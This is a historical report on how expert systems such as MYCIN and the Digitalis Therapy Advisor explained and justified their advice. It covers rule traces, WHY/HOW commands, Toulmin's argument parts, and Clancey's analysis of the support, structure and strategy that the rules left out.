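# From describing a decision to justifying it: how intelligent systems came to give reasons, and where the early reasons fell short

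## What it means to explain a decision and to justify it

In artificial intelligence, a justification is an account of why a program's advice, or a step or rule behind that advice, is reasonable. It goes beyond reporting what the program did. A program can apply its rules correctly and still give bad advice because a rule is wrong or does not fit the case, and a user who sees only a list of the rules may be unable to tell. Researchers began to insist on this distinction around 1980, while working on expert systems, which give advice in a narrow field by applying knowledge written down from human experts. The distinction also applies to later programs that learn from data, and to the language models that now write out reasons for their answers on request.

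### Expert systems, and why their builders wanted explanations

Many early expert systems stored their knowledge as rules, if-then statements that link findings to a conclusion or an action. MYCIN, a Stanford University program, used such rules to advise physicians on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives one of them in English, roughly as follows: if the organism is gram-negative (the result of a laboratory staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence that it is Neisseria, a kind of bacterium. The conclusion carries a weight of 0.8, where 1.0 would mean certainty. *Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981) reports that MYCIN had about 450 rules and 500 to 1,000 separate facts, which its builders needed two years to assemble and debug.

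The program works backwards. It starts from a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and looks up the rules that could settle it. Each rule has conditions, and a condition whose truth is still unknown becomes a new goal, with rules of its own. When the program reaches something that no rule can settle, it puts a question to the user. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues print, the goal of identifying an organism led to the goal of finding its broader category, and this led to the question whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. A physician at the keyboard sees only the question. (Some expert systems run the other way, from the data forward to whatever follows from them. Buchanan preferred this for one reason: experts could more easily predict what a new rule would do.)

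One motive for explanation was to let users see why the program asked a question. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, by the builders of MYCIN, lists five motives: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It adds that physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice, and so must understand its basis. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) focuses more on error. Expert systems use rules of thumb that work in most cases but fail in unusual ones, so a suspicious user should be able to ask for the method and the reasons behind it. He also compares the program with a human consultant, whom a physician would ask whether some factor had been considered and what difference it had made.

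The MYCIN group surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were their top requirement for a consultation program. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, cites a ranking of fifteen desired abilities in which explaining decisions also came first, while never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. These results show what physicians asked for, which may differ from what improves their decisions.

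The motives for explaining a decision can also conflict, because a persuasive explanation is welcome when the advice is right but harmful when it is wrong. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, noted that some explanations may leave a user happy with a conclusion without supplying what the user would need to refute it. He proposed judging an explanation by whether it enables the user to act on the conclusion or reject it.

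### Four questions about one piece of advice

Suppose a car maintenance program concludes that a clogged fuel filter made an engine die. If a driver asks what the program decided, the conclusion is the answer. The driver might also ask how the program reached that conclusion, why it approached the problem that way, or why anyone should believe the rule it used. Southwick, who uses this example, answers each of these three questions with a different category of explanation.

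A trace explanation describes how the program reached its conclusion by restating its trace, the record of the steps it took in this case, in ordinary language. For example, the driver reported that the engine spluttered, and the program has a rule that if the engine coughs, the filter may be at fault. A strategic explanation describes why the system pursued its goals or asked its questions in a certain order. Here, an engine has three subsystems to check, and the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there. Southwick answers the doubt about the rule by explaining that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine fails. He calls this a deep explanation because it draws on a causal model of the field underlying the rules. It is a justification in the sense defined above.

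Southwick expresses the same contrast in symbols. Suppose a program has the fact *P* and the rules *P → R* and *R → S*, and derives *S* from them.

- The trace explanation is: *S*, because *P*, *P → R* and *R → S*.
- A strategic explanation says why the program picked *P → R* when it did, for example because it tries its rules from left to right.
- The deep explanation opens up a rule: *P → R* holds because *P → P′* and *P′ → R*.

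The intermediate step *P′* appears nowhere in the original rules, so it has to come from somewhere else, "perhaps from another database". A builder can get a trace explanation from the rules and a record of their use, but must supply a causal model before the program can justify a decision with a deep explanation. A user may then ask why *P → P′* holds. No program can store an answer to every such question, and in medicine, as Mueller and colleagues point out, the causal relations may be poorly understood.

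Users asked for reasons of this kind in informal trials that Swartout held in the spring of 1979 with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. Medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud, which Swartout answered himself. Some questions were about method, such as how the program calculated a target amount of the drug, and others asked for reasons. One person, reading the recommendations, asked why the dose should go down temporarily, and Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could have answered questions about its method by translating its own code into English, but it could not have answered the question about surgery, because its code did not contain the medical knowledge behind the reduction. The trials show that people ask for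 justifications without prompting, but Swartout did not formally analyze the transcripts, so they are weak evidence of how often people want them.

They also found a question about the meaning of a word, which fits none of Southwick's categories. The program had asked whether the patient's kidney function was stable, and the user could not tell whether "stable" included function that was abnormal but steady.

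### The parts of an argument

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), a book about how people defend claims in law, science and ordinary life, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described more exactly what a justification adds. He divided an argument into six parts, where logicians had usually divided it into premises and a conclusion. In his standard example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject. Asked what this rests on, the speaker offers grounds (Toulmin's word is *data*), namely that Harry was born in Bermuda. A challenger may accept the grounds and still ask what they have to do with the claim. The speaker then gives a warrant, a general statement that licenses the step, which here is that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) quotes Toulmin as saying that warrants "can act as bridges". If the challenger also doubts the warrant, the speaker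 must produce backing for it, here the law on nationality. A qualifier such as "generally" or "presumably" marks how strongly the claim holds, and a rebuttal names the circumstances in which it fails.

The clogged filter fits the scheme well, although Southwick's example leaves the rebuttal for someone else to fill in.

| Part | Harry | The engine | Which explanation supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
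| Claim | He is a British subject | A clogged filter made the engine die | The advice itself |
| Grounds | He was born in Bermuda | The engine spluttered | Trace explanation |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject | If the engine coughs, the filter may be at fault | Trace explanation, if it prints the rule; justification |
| Qualifier | "Presumably" | "May be" | The wording or weight of the rule |
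| Backing | The law on nationality | A clogged filter keeps petrol from the carburettor | Justification |
| Rebuttal | Unless both his parents were foreigners | Unless petrol is still reaching the carburettor | None of Southwick's three |

A trace explanation gives the user the grounds for a decision. It often states the warrant too, since many systems print the rule they used, but without its backing. A driver who doubts that coughing has anything to do with filters learns nothing from rereading the rule. A justification addresses that doubt by supplying the backing along with the warrant.

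The causal story about petrol, which is the rule's backing, shows only that a clogged filter *could* have stopped the engine. An empty tank or a broken fuel pump would also starve the engine, so the story supports only the "may" in the rule. It is more useful for showing when to set the rule aside. Someone who knows that the filter matters because petrol has to pass through it can check whether petrol is getting through and, if it is, reject the advice. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982), an analysis of what MYCIN's rules omitted, makes the same point about expert physicians, who can break a rule in an unusual case because they can reason about what justifies it. In Toulmin's terms, a person who has the backing can often work out the rebuttals unaided.

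The table has no row for strategic explanations because Toulmin's parts describe a finished argument, while a strategy is a way of searching for one. Knowing that the program checked the fuel system first may reassure a driver that the search was sensible, but it is not evidence that the filter is to blame.

Researchers on expert systems took up Toulmin's scheme. In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat use it to predict that explanations with adequate justification should be more persuasive and lead to greater trust and acceptance. The prediction does not address whether users will believe the system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

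### A conflict over words

Researchers do not agree on the terms for explaining and justifying a decision. Even "explain" can apply to either an event or a piece of reasoning. Southwick notes that rain explains why a dog comes in soaking wet, while an account of how someone arrived at the idea of rain explains their reasoning. "Why" is also used in different ways. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) follows an older scheme in which "why" explanations contain justifications and "how" explanations contain traces. But when a user typed WHY into MYCIN, the program showed the rule for which it needed an answer.

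Swartout argues that the explanation methods of his day could describe what a program did but could not justify it. He defines justifications as explanations that tell why a system's actions are reasonable "in terms of principles of the domain", which makes a justification one kind of explanation. He draws a comparison with a cook who can follow a recipe and bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. Clancey, who studied the same lack of reasons in MYCIN, writes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that he uses "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, and that he means making something clear more than showing it to be right.

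Mueller and colleagues define the terms differently. Their review calls an account of why a system made one particular determination a "local justification", and an account of how the system works in general a "global explanation". They therefore write that the early systems showed users the justification and left out the explanation. This sounds like the reverse of Swartout's complaint about the same systems, mainly because he uses the terms differently. Restating the rules behind the filter diagnosis is description for Swartout, because it gives no reasons for the rules, and justification for Mueller and colleagues, because it concerns a single case.

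The rest of this report follows Swartout's usage. Explanation is the general term, and a justification is an explanation that gives reasons for a step, a rule or a piece of advice. A justification may cover one case or the whole system.

A justification can be true and still misreport the program. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the decision. If the car program used only its rule about coughing engines, the story about petrol is sound mechanics but played no part in the diagnosis. A post hoc justification is one that a person or program composes after or apart from the process that produced the decision. It may be excellent or empty. Mueller and colleagues give the example of an assurance that a system rests on the input of the country's best physicians, which may win users over without revealing its weak points. Even an honest justification is not proof.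 Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that in the 1970s his group took the explanation of a rule to be objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He later saw it as a design rationale, written after the fact, that helps readers interpret and improve the rule.

### From the 1970s to the present

Mueller and colleagues sort the history into three generations. In the first, from the late 1970s, systems mostly paraphrased their own rules. In the second, from the mid-1980s, builders tried to take account of the user, the user's goals and the earlier conversation. The third began in the mid-2010s and deals with machine learning. The scheme is useful if the boundaries between generations are treated as approximate, since work on reasons and on fitting them to the user was under way by 1981.

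- **1973–1977.** The first journal article on MYCIN, in 1973, shows a command that displays the current rule in English. The fuller facility followed by 1975, and Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, described it in detail.
- **1981–1983.** Swartout presented XPLAIN, which keeps a record of the reasons behind a program as it builds the program, first in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) and then at length in 1983. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) described a prototype that fitted causal explanations to the user. Clancey published his analysis of MYCIN's rules.
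- **Mid-1980s to early 1990s.** Second-generation systems treated explanation as a dialogue, and many doubled as tutors.
- **Early 1990s to early 2010s.** Expert systems lost favour, and research on explaining them shrank with them. Mueller and colleagues call these two decades the "Explainability Winter". Tests on users did continue: Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, gave auditors trace, justification and strategy explanations and compared the effects.
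- **Mid-2010s to 2020.** Neural networks brought the subject back, because often not even their developers knew how they worked. Mueller and colleagues expected the new systems to have trouble producing even the simple explanations that critics had found inadequate in the early 1980s. Chari and colleagues argued that a view into the network would not be enough, and asked for explanations that also state where the knowledge came from and suit the user's situation.
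- **Since the early 2020s.** Large language models write fluent justifications for almost any answer, with no stored rule or causal model that a user could check them against.

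## Explaining a decision by repeating the rules that produced it

MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the program's builders, added a command called RULE that displayed the rule behind the question MYCIN was asking. The display was in LISP, the system's programming language, so only programmers could read it. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that the group realised at its weekly meetings that the same display in English would partly justify the question to a physician. They wrote a translator, and in 1973 displaying the translated rule was the only way the program could explain itself.

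An essay by Gorry from the same year set a higher standard. Gorry, who came from an MIT group that had built a program for diagnosing acute kidney failure, wrote that such a program must identify the steps and facts behind a deduction in terms a physician understands, so that an expert can correct them. RULE showed only a single rule, which fell short of this standard. Randall Davis then joined the MYCIN project and extended the command in TEIRESIAS, a companion program for inspecting and correcting MYCIN's knowledge. He turned RULE into WHY, which a user could type several times in a row to follow the reasoning up to the program's topmost goal, and added HOW for going back down. The user instructions in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* still offer RULE for seeing the rule alone, and WHY for a more detailed answer.

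### Turning a rule into English

MYCIN could translate its rules into English because its builders had written them in a very restricted language. According to Scott and colleagues, every rule combined a few functions from a library of 60, and each function had a template with blanks. The rule about Neisseria in the previous section ends with the function CONCLUDE, whose template has blanks for an object, an attribute, a value, the certainty of the rule's conditions, and the certainty the conclusion would have if those conditions definitely held. For this rule, the attribute is identity, the value is Neisseria, and the last number is 0.8. The translator put an English phrase into each blank to produce the sentence the user read.

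The builders did not have to write an English description of each new rule if it used the standard functions. The templates also let the program search its own knowledge. To find every rule that could identify an organism as Neisseria, it took the rules that draw conclusions about identity and kept those with Neisseria in the value blank.

### The history tree

To show how one question led to another, the program needed a record of its steps as well as rules in English. Davis describes the design in *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS. He chose the use of one rule as the smallest step worth explaining. He then added code to MYCIN to record every attempt to use a rule, and arranged the record as a tree of goals because MYCIN worked by breaking goals into smaller ones.

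Each node of this history tree holds one goal and a note of how the program pursued it, by asking the user or by trying rules. For each rule the program also notes whether it succeeded and, if it failed, why. When a condition of a rule gives rise to a new goal, the new node hangs below the node that contains the rule. Scott and colleagues print part of the tree for the hospital-infection question in the previous section:

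- **Identity of the organism:** question 7 to the user; rule 9 failed, rule 3 succeeded.
  - **Gram stain:** question 11 to the user; no rules available.
  - **Category of the organism:** rule 37 succeeded.
    - **Whether the patient caught the infection in hospital:** question 15 to the user; no rules available.

WHY moves up this tree. The program finds the rule that needs the missing fact, then the goal that rule serves, and prints both. HOW moves down, from a goal or a condition to whatever established it. When the user in this consultation asked how MYCIN had concluded that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, the program cited rule 27 and its certainty of 0.8. For the Gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question. HOW also works on unfinished goals. In one of Davis's examples, the program reports that it is using one rule, has already used a second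 and will try a third later.

Because "why" can mean many things, MYCIN began each answer by restating the question as it had interpreted it. It then gave the higher goal and the rule, listing the conditions it had established separately from those it had not.

### Question 23

Clancey prints a longer example from a consultation about J. Smith, a patient with meningitis. At question 23, MYCIN asks whether Smith is a compromised host, someone with weak defences against infection. The user types WHY three times before answering.

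| Request | Goal that MYCIN gives | Rule that MYCIN prints |
|---|---|---|
| First WHY | To find out whether Smith is immunosuppressed | Rule 343: if Smith is not a compromised host, it is definite (1.0) that he is not immunosuppressed |
| Second WHY | To find out whether Smith has received corticosteroids | Rule 395: if Smith is not immunosuppressed, it is definite (1.0) that he has not received corticosteroids |
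| Third WHY | To find the organisms causing the infection | Rule 543: if Smith is receiving corticosteroids, there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* |

MYCIN reports that it has already established the three other conditions of Rule 543: the infection is meningitis, it is bacterial, and only circumstantial evidence is available.

The user now knows that a "yes" to the question would leave open the possibility that steroids had exposed Smith to these bacteria, and that a "no" would rule it out. The user answers "no". MYCIN concludes from rules 343 and 395 that Smith has had no steroids, so rule 543 fails on its fourth condition and MYCIN never needs to ask about steroids. After the consultation, the user asks whether the program considered steroids and how it knew that Smith had not received any. MYCIN cites rule 395 and refers back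 to question 23.

The three answers help a physician check the program. A physician who knows that Smith took steroids last month, but did not think of him as a compromised host, can see that one careless "no" will remove the steroids from consideration. RULE would have displayed only rule 343, which does not include steroids.

### What the numbers mean

The numbers in brackets are certainty factors, MYCIN's measure of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, on a scale from −1 to 1. The program translated 1.0 as "definite", values such as 0.8 as "strongly suggestive", and values such as 0.2 as "weakly suggestive". When several rules bore on the same conclusion, MYCIN kept a running total. In one session that Scott and colleagues print, the physician had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74.

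MYCIN's certainty factors are easy to mistake for probabilities. In one session it listed eight candidates for the identity of a single organism, with certainties that add up to 2.51, whereas the probabilities of eight mutually exclusive possibilities can add up to no more than 1. Clancey found that in rules linking causes to diseases, the certainty factors also mix the strength of the association with a judgement of how important it is to consider the diagnosis when choosing treatment. The 0.4 for *E. coli* in rule 543 may therefore reflect partly how common it is in the patients the rule covers and partly how much harm would come from leaving it untreated. A reader of the explanation sees the number but cannot separate the two.

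The word "established" in an answer to WHY can also mislead. By the definitions Davis gives, an ordinary condition counts as true once its certainty exceeds 0.2, so a fact described as established in MYCIN's answer may be far from certain. A careful user could find the fact's certainty with HOW. Davis also had TEIRESIAS print the numerical range behind phrases such as "known, but not with certainty", because the stock English wording had often proved unclear.

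He also used certainty factors to control the amount of detail in an explanation. A user who tired of climbing one rule at a time could type a number after WHY. TEIRESIAS measured each step in the reasoning as −log CF, where CF is the rule's certainty factor, and scaled the whole distance to the top goal to 10. "WHY 4" therefore covered four tenths of that distance in one answer. If the answer was too brief, the command EXPLAIN covered the same stretch again in smaller steps.

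A rule with certainty 1.0 has a length of zero on this measure, on the theory that rules true by definition tell the user nothing. Rules 343 and 395 would both have zero length, so the compressed answer to question 23 could skip from the compromised host to the organisms. That suits a specialist, but a student who did not know that steroids weaken the immune system would miss the step they needed. Davis acknowledged that the measure took no account of what the user knew, and he offered it only as a rough way to adjust the level of detail, with no formal justification.

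### Questions after the consultation

WHY and HOW cover only the steps next to the current one. Shortliffe wrote a module that accepted wider questions in typed English, and Carli Scott later expanded it. They relied on the small vocabulary of infectious disease, with a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns, and did not try to solve the general problem of understanding language.

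Scott and colleagues trace how the module answers a question about when the program decides that an organism is a contaminant, a microbe that got into the sample by accident. The module first replaces each word with a standard synonym, so that "decide" becomes "conclude". It matches the result against its patterns and classifies the question as a request for rules. It then splits the question into a part about conditions ("when do you conclude") and a part about conclusions ("that a organism is a contaminant"). It scores the attributes that the words in each part might refer to, and finds no restriction on the conditions and "contaminant" as the attribute the conclusion must mention. Finally, it lists the ten rules that draw conclusions about contaminants and prints whichever ones the user picks.

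The module could also explain why something had not happened, which WHY could not do. One user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The program replied that only rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and that this rule required a round organism. When the user asked why the organism was not round, the program replied that it had concluded with certainty that the organism was rod-shaped. The module could handle questions that rested on a false assumption. If a user asked why MYCIN had not diagnosed an *E. coli* infection when it had, the module explained how MYCIN had reached the diagnosis.

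Scott and colleagues concluded that such simple language processing could give comprehensive answers in a narrow field. They supported this with sample exchanges, which show the range of questions the module could handle but not how often it misunderstood real physicians.

### Stored text and translated code

Other builders used a simpler method, canned text, which a programmer writes in advance and the program displays when needed. Error messages are the most familiar example. Swartout lists the weaknesses of canned text. A programmer can change the code without changing the text, and the explanation then no longer matches what the program does. Someone must also foresee every question. And because the program has no model of what the text means, it cannot restate an answer at another level of detail or offer an analogy.

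*A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (1977) describes Swartout's revision of a program first built by Pauker, Silverman and Gorry. The revised Advisor could explain itself, mostly by translating its own code. Swartout wrote it in OWL, an English-based programming language under development at MIT, and tried to make each procedure correspond to an idea physicians would recognise. The Advisor could translate a procedure to show how it handled patients in general, or its trace to show what it had done for a particular patient. For example, it could print its general method for calcium, which makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. If the calcium level was above 10, or the patient was receiving calcium intravenously, it set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75, and otherwise to 1.00.

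Even this program needed some canned text, which the programmer had written in advance. In a sample session, the Advisor asks whether the heartbeat is regular, and the user types "why?" The first two sentences of the reply are translated from the program's current goals, to begin therapy and to check the heart rhythm. A canned passage then gives the medical reason: in a patient with atrial fibrillation, a regular beat may be a sign of digitalis poisoning. The translated sentences showed the user which step the program was on, but only the canned text explained why the heartbeat mattered.

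The Advisor's account of how it checked one patient's thyroid function shows what translated code was like to read. The user had reported myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency. In the account that Swartout reprints, the program describes four things it then did:

1. It added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions".
2. It removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions", and listed the conditions that were left.
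3. It set the factor of reduction due to myxedema to 0.67, where it had previously been undetermined.
4. It added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction".

The third step is the medical decision. The other three are bookkeeping that lets the program look up later why it made a reduction. A physician would do all this without thinking and is likely to find the description confusing. The reader also has to infer from the word "reduction" and the number 0.67 that the patient will get less digitalis.

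### What the method achieved

This text is clumsy, but it is readable English produced from the program's own record, which was hard to do in the 1970s. Mueller and colleagues call it a substantial advance, and note that MYCIN's builders did not at first see the lack of deeper reasons as a deficiency. The builders expected users to be generally familiar with the rules of thumb, and to follow the advice once experts had tested and certified the program. According to *Explanation as a primary task in problem solving*, a later article in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, MYCIN's two queries became the foundation of nearly all explanation facilities.

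The method's main strength was accuracy. If a programmer changed a rule or a procedure, the explanation changed too, because the program generated its explanations from its rules and procedures. Davis ranked accuracy above ease of understanding, though he admitted he was tempted to "dress things up just a bit" where MYCIN's behaviour was unimpressive. He resisted because experts would use the explanations to find errors.

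Davis demonstrates this with an error he planted by deleting a rule. MYCIN then named *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a likely cause of an infection, and Davis, playing the expert, objected. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which applied only if the category of the organism was unknown. The HOW command showed that two rules for finding the category had failed, one of them because the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. The knowledge base had no rule for a patient like this one, and the expert could now add one. Because Davis knew what he had removed, the session shows how the tool works but not how often other experts would succeed with it.

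The guarantee of accuracy covered only the rules. The explanation routines relied on built-in assumptions about how MYCIN applied them. Davis writes that almost any change to the way MYCIN ran its rules required a matching change to the explanation code. Without that change, the explanations could stop matching what the program did. MYCIN also could not explain much of its final choice of drugs, because that was carried out by complex LISP code instead of rules. Clancey later reworked that part of the program, and *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes how the new version records its decisions so that it can explain them.

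Davis also doubted that the method would work for every kind of program. MYCIN's rules came from experts who had tried to write down their own reasoning, so a physician could follow them. A program that made diagnoses by calculating probabilities might be just as effective, but he could not imagine how replaying its arithmetic would make sense to a physician who did not know the program. A builder also could not add this kind of explanation to an existing system, because it depended on choices made early in the design.

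### Where repeating the rules falls short

An explanation translated from code is only as clear as the code. The Advisor's explanations used nearly the same names as its variables and followed the order of its procedures. Swartout concluded that the programmer had to write the whole system in a form that a physician could understand, which might be difficult or even impossible. The programmer could not simply remove the bookkeeping in the thyroid example, because the program needed it to run.

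The explanations also took no account of the person reading them. A professor and a first-year student who typed WHY at question 23 would get the same three rules. Wallis and Shortliffe complained that MYCIN did not fit its explanations to the questioner's aims or characteristics, and that anyone who wanted to understand the overall reasoning had to ask for every rule involved. The builders collected examples of poor answers in a seminar series in 1979 and 1980. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that they found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come before. MYCIN always interpreted such a question the same way, so a physician who typed WHY to ask why the program was requesting a fact at that point, or requesting it rather than another, got an answer to a different question.

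Repeated questions could not uncover the reason for a rule either. Someone who reads rule 543 may wonder why steroids should point to *E. coli*, but typing WHY again only moves up to the next goal. In a similar example from Davis, a rule links *Pseudomonas* with infections caught in hospital. A novice might well ask why that is true, but MYCIN had no representation of the reason, which is that some bacteria are very common in hospitals.

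This was a minor inconvenience for a builder who already knew the reasons. Similarly, Gilbert (1989) writes in *Explanation and dialogue* that edited traces of a program's reasoning helped people debug a knowledge base but were of limited value to most users.

Builders had assumed that a program explains its advice when it recounts the steps that led to it. In 1988 Johanna Moore and Swartout called this mistake the "recap as explanation myth". As Mueller and colleagues summarise the objection, a recap may be true but incomprehensible, or not what the user wanted to know. Moore and Swartout wanted programs to compose an explanation for a particular person and purpose, explain it another way if the first attempt failed, and interpret follow-up questions in light of the conversation so far.

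Davis anticipated much of this. One of his basic assumptions was that a recap of a program's steps can explain its decision, and he called this perhaps the greatest limitation of his approach. He observed that people who have solved a hard problem often explain the solution in a way that differs from a review of what they did and can be far more compact. He thought programs might do the same, but only if their builders gave them a new and separate basis for explanation.

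## What the rules left out: reasons, structure and strategy

One of MYCIN's rules barred the program from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. William Clancey, who joined the project in January 1975, knew what every word of the rule meant but could not see why it was correct, and that April he wrote an essay asking why it was so hard to understand. Clancey recalled in 1993 that he also wondered whether MYCIN could be said to reason if it did not understand the rule either. He met the problem again when he built GUIDON, a program that taught medical students from MYCIN's rules, and found that MYCIN's explanations could do little for students.

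Davis had suggested that programs might need a separate basis for their explanations. Clancey worked out what that basis would have to contain by analyzing the rules. His full analysis appeared in 1983.

### Three kinds of missing knowledge

Clancey's main example is rule 543, the steroids rule from question 23 in the previous section. It links corticosteroids to *E. coli* and two other bacteria in patients with bacterial meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain). He names three kinds of knowledge that a person needs to understand this rule and that MYCIN lacked.

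He calls the first "support", the knowledge that justifies the rule. Steroids weaken the immune response, which makes the patient susceptible to Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that normally live in the body. MYCIN stored the steroids and the bacteria but not the causal steps between them.

Structure is the way the concepts of a field fit together. Taking steroids is one of several conditions that make a patient a compromised host. The three bacteria are all gram-negative rods, a group that rarely causes bacterial meningitis. A physician can use these categories to state a broader rule, that a compromised host with bacterial meningitis may be infected by an unusual organism. MYCIN had no such rule, and its knowledge base did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

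Strategy is the plan that determines when to consider the rule. A physician keeps a differential, a list of the diagnoses under consideration, and asks about steroids when looking for anything that might broaden that list.

The order of MYCIN's questions came from two sources that its explanations did not reveal. The first was the order of conditions within a rule, which the rule's author had usually chosen for a purpose. Rule 543 checks for meningitis before it checks whether the meningitis is bacterial, because physicians narrow down from a general disease to a specific one. The second was the order of the rules themselves, which nobody had planned. MYCIN tried rules by number, and the numbers reflected when someone had typed them in. It considered alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule, number 535, came first. Citing the rule numbers would have accurately explained why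 MYCIN asked about alcohol first, but it would not have justified that order.

*NEOMYCIN* (Clancey and Letsinger, 1981) examines other hidden decisions in the rule about alcoholism. The rule requires the patient to be at least 17. This condition stops the program from asking whether a small child drinks, but an explanation would print it alongside the medical conditions as if it were the same sort of evidence. Another condition restricts the rule to cases with no laboratory evidence. A companion rule covers cases with such evidence and gives alcoholism less weight. The rule writers had produced 40 such pairs without stating the principle behind them, which is that circumstantial evidence still counts after the laboratory has found something, but carries less weight.

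Southwick later matched Clancey's categories to his own three types of explanation. Support supplies deep explanations, strategy supplies strategic ones, and structure is available for trace explanations. The last match overstates what MYCIN's traces could explain. They showed which rules the system had used, but could not show a student that steroids and alcoholism belong to the same group of risk factors.

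### Four kinds of reason for a rule

Not every rule needs a causal story. Clancey sorted MYCIN's rules by the kind of reason that connects the condition to the conclusion.

| Kind of rule | What connects condition and conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The properties of a class | A gram-negative rod that cannot grow in oxygen may be *Bacteroides* (0.6) |
| Cause | A process in the body | A patient taking steroids may have an infection with *E. coli* |
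| World fact | Common knowledge, including how people live | A male patient is not pregnant |
| Domain fact | A definition used in the field | A drug taken by mouth and poorly absorbed was not administered adequately |

A short answer is enough for three of these kinds. Someone who asks about the poorly absorbed drug only needs to know that "adequately" means the drug reached a high enough level in the body. But even a short answer can show that a rule is weak. For example, the assumption that nobody under 17 is an alcoholic is a generalization about society, and Clancey suggested that such rules should carry a certainty factor like the others.

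Causal rules take more work, and how fully anyone can explain them depends on the state of medical knowledge. Clancey borrowed a scale from Szolovits and Pauker. At one end are mechanisms, which scientists can model well. In the middle are complications, where physicians know that one problem leads to another but not under exactly what conditions. At the other end are empirical associations, which are correlations that nobody can yet explain. Most of MYCIN's causal rules described complications, so the builders could not have stored a full mechanism for them.

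### From growing bones to discoloured teeth

The tetracycline rule, which in the 1983 version applies to patients under eight, is a causal rule with a well-known explanation. Clancey expands it into a chain:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds in the child's growing bones, a process called chelation.
3. The child's teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change in the body.
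5. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

The second and third steps are facts about the body, while the fourth is a judgement about what people mind. The children's permanent teeth turn black, and the harm is largely social. MYCIN's rule goes directly from the first step to the last and does not show that it rests on such a judgement.

A rule that leaves out the steps in the middle does no harm in ordinary practice, because those steps are the same for every child. Builders often called such rules "compiled knowledge", by analogy with a program translated into a form that runs faster but is harder for people to read. Clancey warns against taking the analogy literally. A programmer has the full program before compiling it, whereas the physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules had mostly not worked through the steps and then deleted them. Their rules were habits of reasoning that had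 evolved to deal with everyday problems.

The chain could also be longer. It leaves out which molecules take part in chelation and under what conditions, and each answer could lead to another question. Clancey notes that the explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds.

People nevertheless stop asking why, usually quite early. Clancey's explanation is that they are satisfied once the chain of reasons reaches a pattern they already know. Most of the rules against giving an antibiotic mention some undesirable change, such as nausea, diarrhoea or sensitivity to light. A reader who knows this pattern needs to learn only that tetracycline discolours teeth, and will not ask why people don't want black teeth. This answers the worry about endless detail, but the right stopping point then depends on the reader and can't be determined from the rule alone.

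### When a general concept explains more than a detail

Clancey's next example is a rule about white blood cells, which help the body fight infection. If the patient's white blood count is below 2.5, the rule says, the infection may be due to *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.5) or *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.5). The low count is called leukopenia, but the rule does not use that word or any other concept between the measurement and the bacteria. Clancey supplies them:

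- The white blood count is below 2.5.
- The patient has leukopenia.
- The patient is immunosuppressed, meaning that the immune response is weak.
- The patient is a compromised host.
- Organisms that normally live in the body can cause an infection.
- These include gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae.
- *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella* are bacteria of this sort.

The list starts with a number, moves to broader and broader descriptions of the patient, and then narrows from a broad class of organisms to three particular ones. The medical argument is the step between the two, from a compromised host to infection by the body's own bacteria. Most of the other steps only classify. MYCIN's rule language had no way to label these links, so even if the builders had added the missing concepts, the program could not have distinguished "is a kind of" from "causes".

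The concept of a compromised host helps a student see why a low white cell count points to *E. coli*, because it fits a picture the student already has, of infection as a war in which the patient's defences are down. It also explains other rules. Steroids suppress the immune system too, so a student who understands the concept can work out much of the steroids rule without help. A scientist asked for a deeper explanation would usually turn to smaller parts, such as how white cells destroy bacteria or how steroids alter the immune system, but those details would not show the student how either one affects the course of an infection.

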